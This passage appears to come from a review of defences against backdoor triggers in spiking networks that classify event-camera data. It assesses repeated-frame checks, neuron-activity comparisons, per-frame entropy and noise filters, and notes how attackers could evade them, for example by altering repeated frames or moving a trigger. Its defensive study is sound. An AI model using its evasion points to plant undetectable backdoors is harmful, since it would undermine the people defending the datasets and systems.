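### Checking for repeated frames

A simpler check, for exactly repeated frames, should catch the other two timing triggers, latency and rate. Every setting of these triggers in the main tests of *T-Backdoor* repeats at least one frame exactly. Two consecutive frames from a real event camera would very rarely match at every pixel unless both were empty or nearly so.

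A defender could therefore flag recordings with identical, non-empty neighbouring frames. This check doesn't require clean data or running the network, and it could be run on both training data and live inputs. Miah and colleagues did not test it. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by changing a few events in the repeated frame. The check also wouldn't catch jitter, which doesn't repeat frames.

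Miah and colleagues instead suggest examining the network's internal activity. They compared which neurons fired for a clean recording and for its triggered version using the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that fired both times divided by the number that fired at least once. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 fire for the clean version and 2, 3 and 4 for the triggered one, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. On CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, about two-thirds of the spikes differed. The timing of the membrane potentials also changed much more on these datasets than on N-MNIST.

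This comparison again requires the clean original. It also lacks a control, and reordering a recording would probably change which neurons fire even in a network without a backdoor. Miah and colleagues leave a working detector for later research.

### Checking frames one at a time

Averages over a whole recording can hide a trigger that appears in only one frame. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño and colleagues compared 116 clean recordings with copies whose first frame contained a full-frame digital flash of both polarities. The structural similarity between them was still 0.95, and the average entropy of the pixel values fell only from 0.87 to 0.81. They therefore proposed checking individual frames by counting ON and OFF events separately and by measuring entropy.

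Entropy here is calculated from the pixel values in one frame, not from the network's predictions. A frame split evenly between two pixel values has an entropy of 1 bit. If a digital flash gives every pixel the same value, the entropy is zero, which makes the frame easy to spot.

Event counts are less reliable. A full-frame flash with one event of each polarity at every pixel contains 32,768 events on a 128 × 128 camera. Amir and colleagues give a typical rate of 100,000 events a second for their gesture camera, so an ordinary 0.375-second frame would contain about 37,500. The flash can therefore have a normal count even though its events are spread unusually evenly.

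Both checks worked poorly when Riaño and colleagues averaged clean and triggered recordings together, even though half of the recordings had the trigger. In the poisoned training set, only one in 11 would have it. They consider checking every frame of every recording highly impractical for large datasets. That would be true for a person, but a dataset buyer could easily run a short program to calculate the entropy of each frame. DVS128-Gesture has fewer than 19,000 training frames at 16 per recording. Riaño and colleagues give no threshold or false-alarm rate for this check.

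The check may work less well on live inputs. A real flashlight rarely gives every pixel the same value, so the entropy would not fall to zero. The defender could instead flag frames in which almost every pixel is active, but other flashing lights would cause false alarms. Riaño and colleagues ran these checks on digital triggers, not on their recordings of real flashes.

### Filtering event noise

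Event cameras produce some events even when nothing changes, and engineers use filters to remove this noise. A defender could use the same filters to remove triggers without deciding whether an input is malicious. Marchisio and colleagues tested two such filters in *DVS-Attacks*, but on networks without a backdoor.

The background activity filter keeps an event only if a neighbouring pixel was active shortly before. Real movement usually activates several nearby pixels, while noise tends to produce isolated events. The mask filter removes pixels whose event count exceeds a limit.

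The first experiment added random noise to DVS128-Gesture. At a noise strength of 0.55, the best background filter raised accuracy by 64%. At a strength of 1.0, accuracy with this filter was only about 33% to 34%. Mask filters with a limit of 50 or less did no better at that strength, but those with a limit of 100 or more did much better. Widening the neighbourhood made the background filter much less useful, because more noise events then had an active neighbour.

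A filter that changes every input has no false-alarm rate, but the drop in accuracy on clean inputs measures the harm it does. The mask filter with a limit of 25 caused the largest drop.

Deliberate attacks were harder to remove than random noise. Marchisio and colleagues designed an attack that moves between pixels to evade the mask filter. Even with the best filter settings, it reduced accuracy on N-MNIST by more than 65%.

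These results don't apply directly to backdoors, but the filters' rules suggest which triggers would survive. The background filter should keep most of a solid square or a full-frame flash, because their neighbouring pixels are active together. It might remove some of the sparse noise in *Event Burst Trigger*. The mask filter might remove a static square whose pixels fire throughout the recording, but a moving square could stay below the limit, as Marchisio and colleagues' attack did. Neither filter is likely to stop a trigger that only reorders frames.

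Both filters work on the original stream of events, before software groups it into frames. They therefore cannot remove a trigger that an attacker writes into the finished frames, as in most of the digital experiments.
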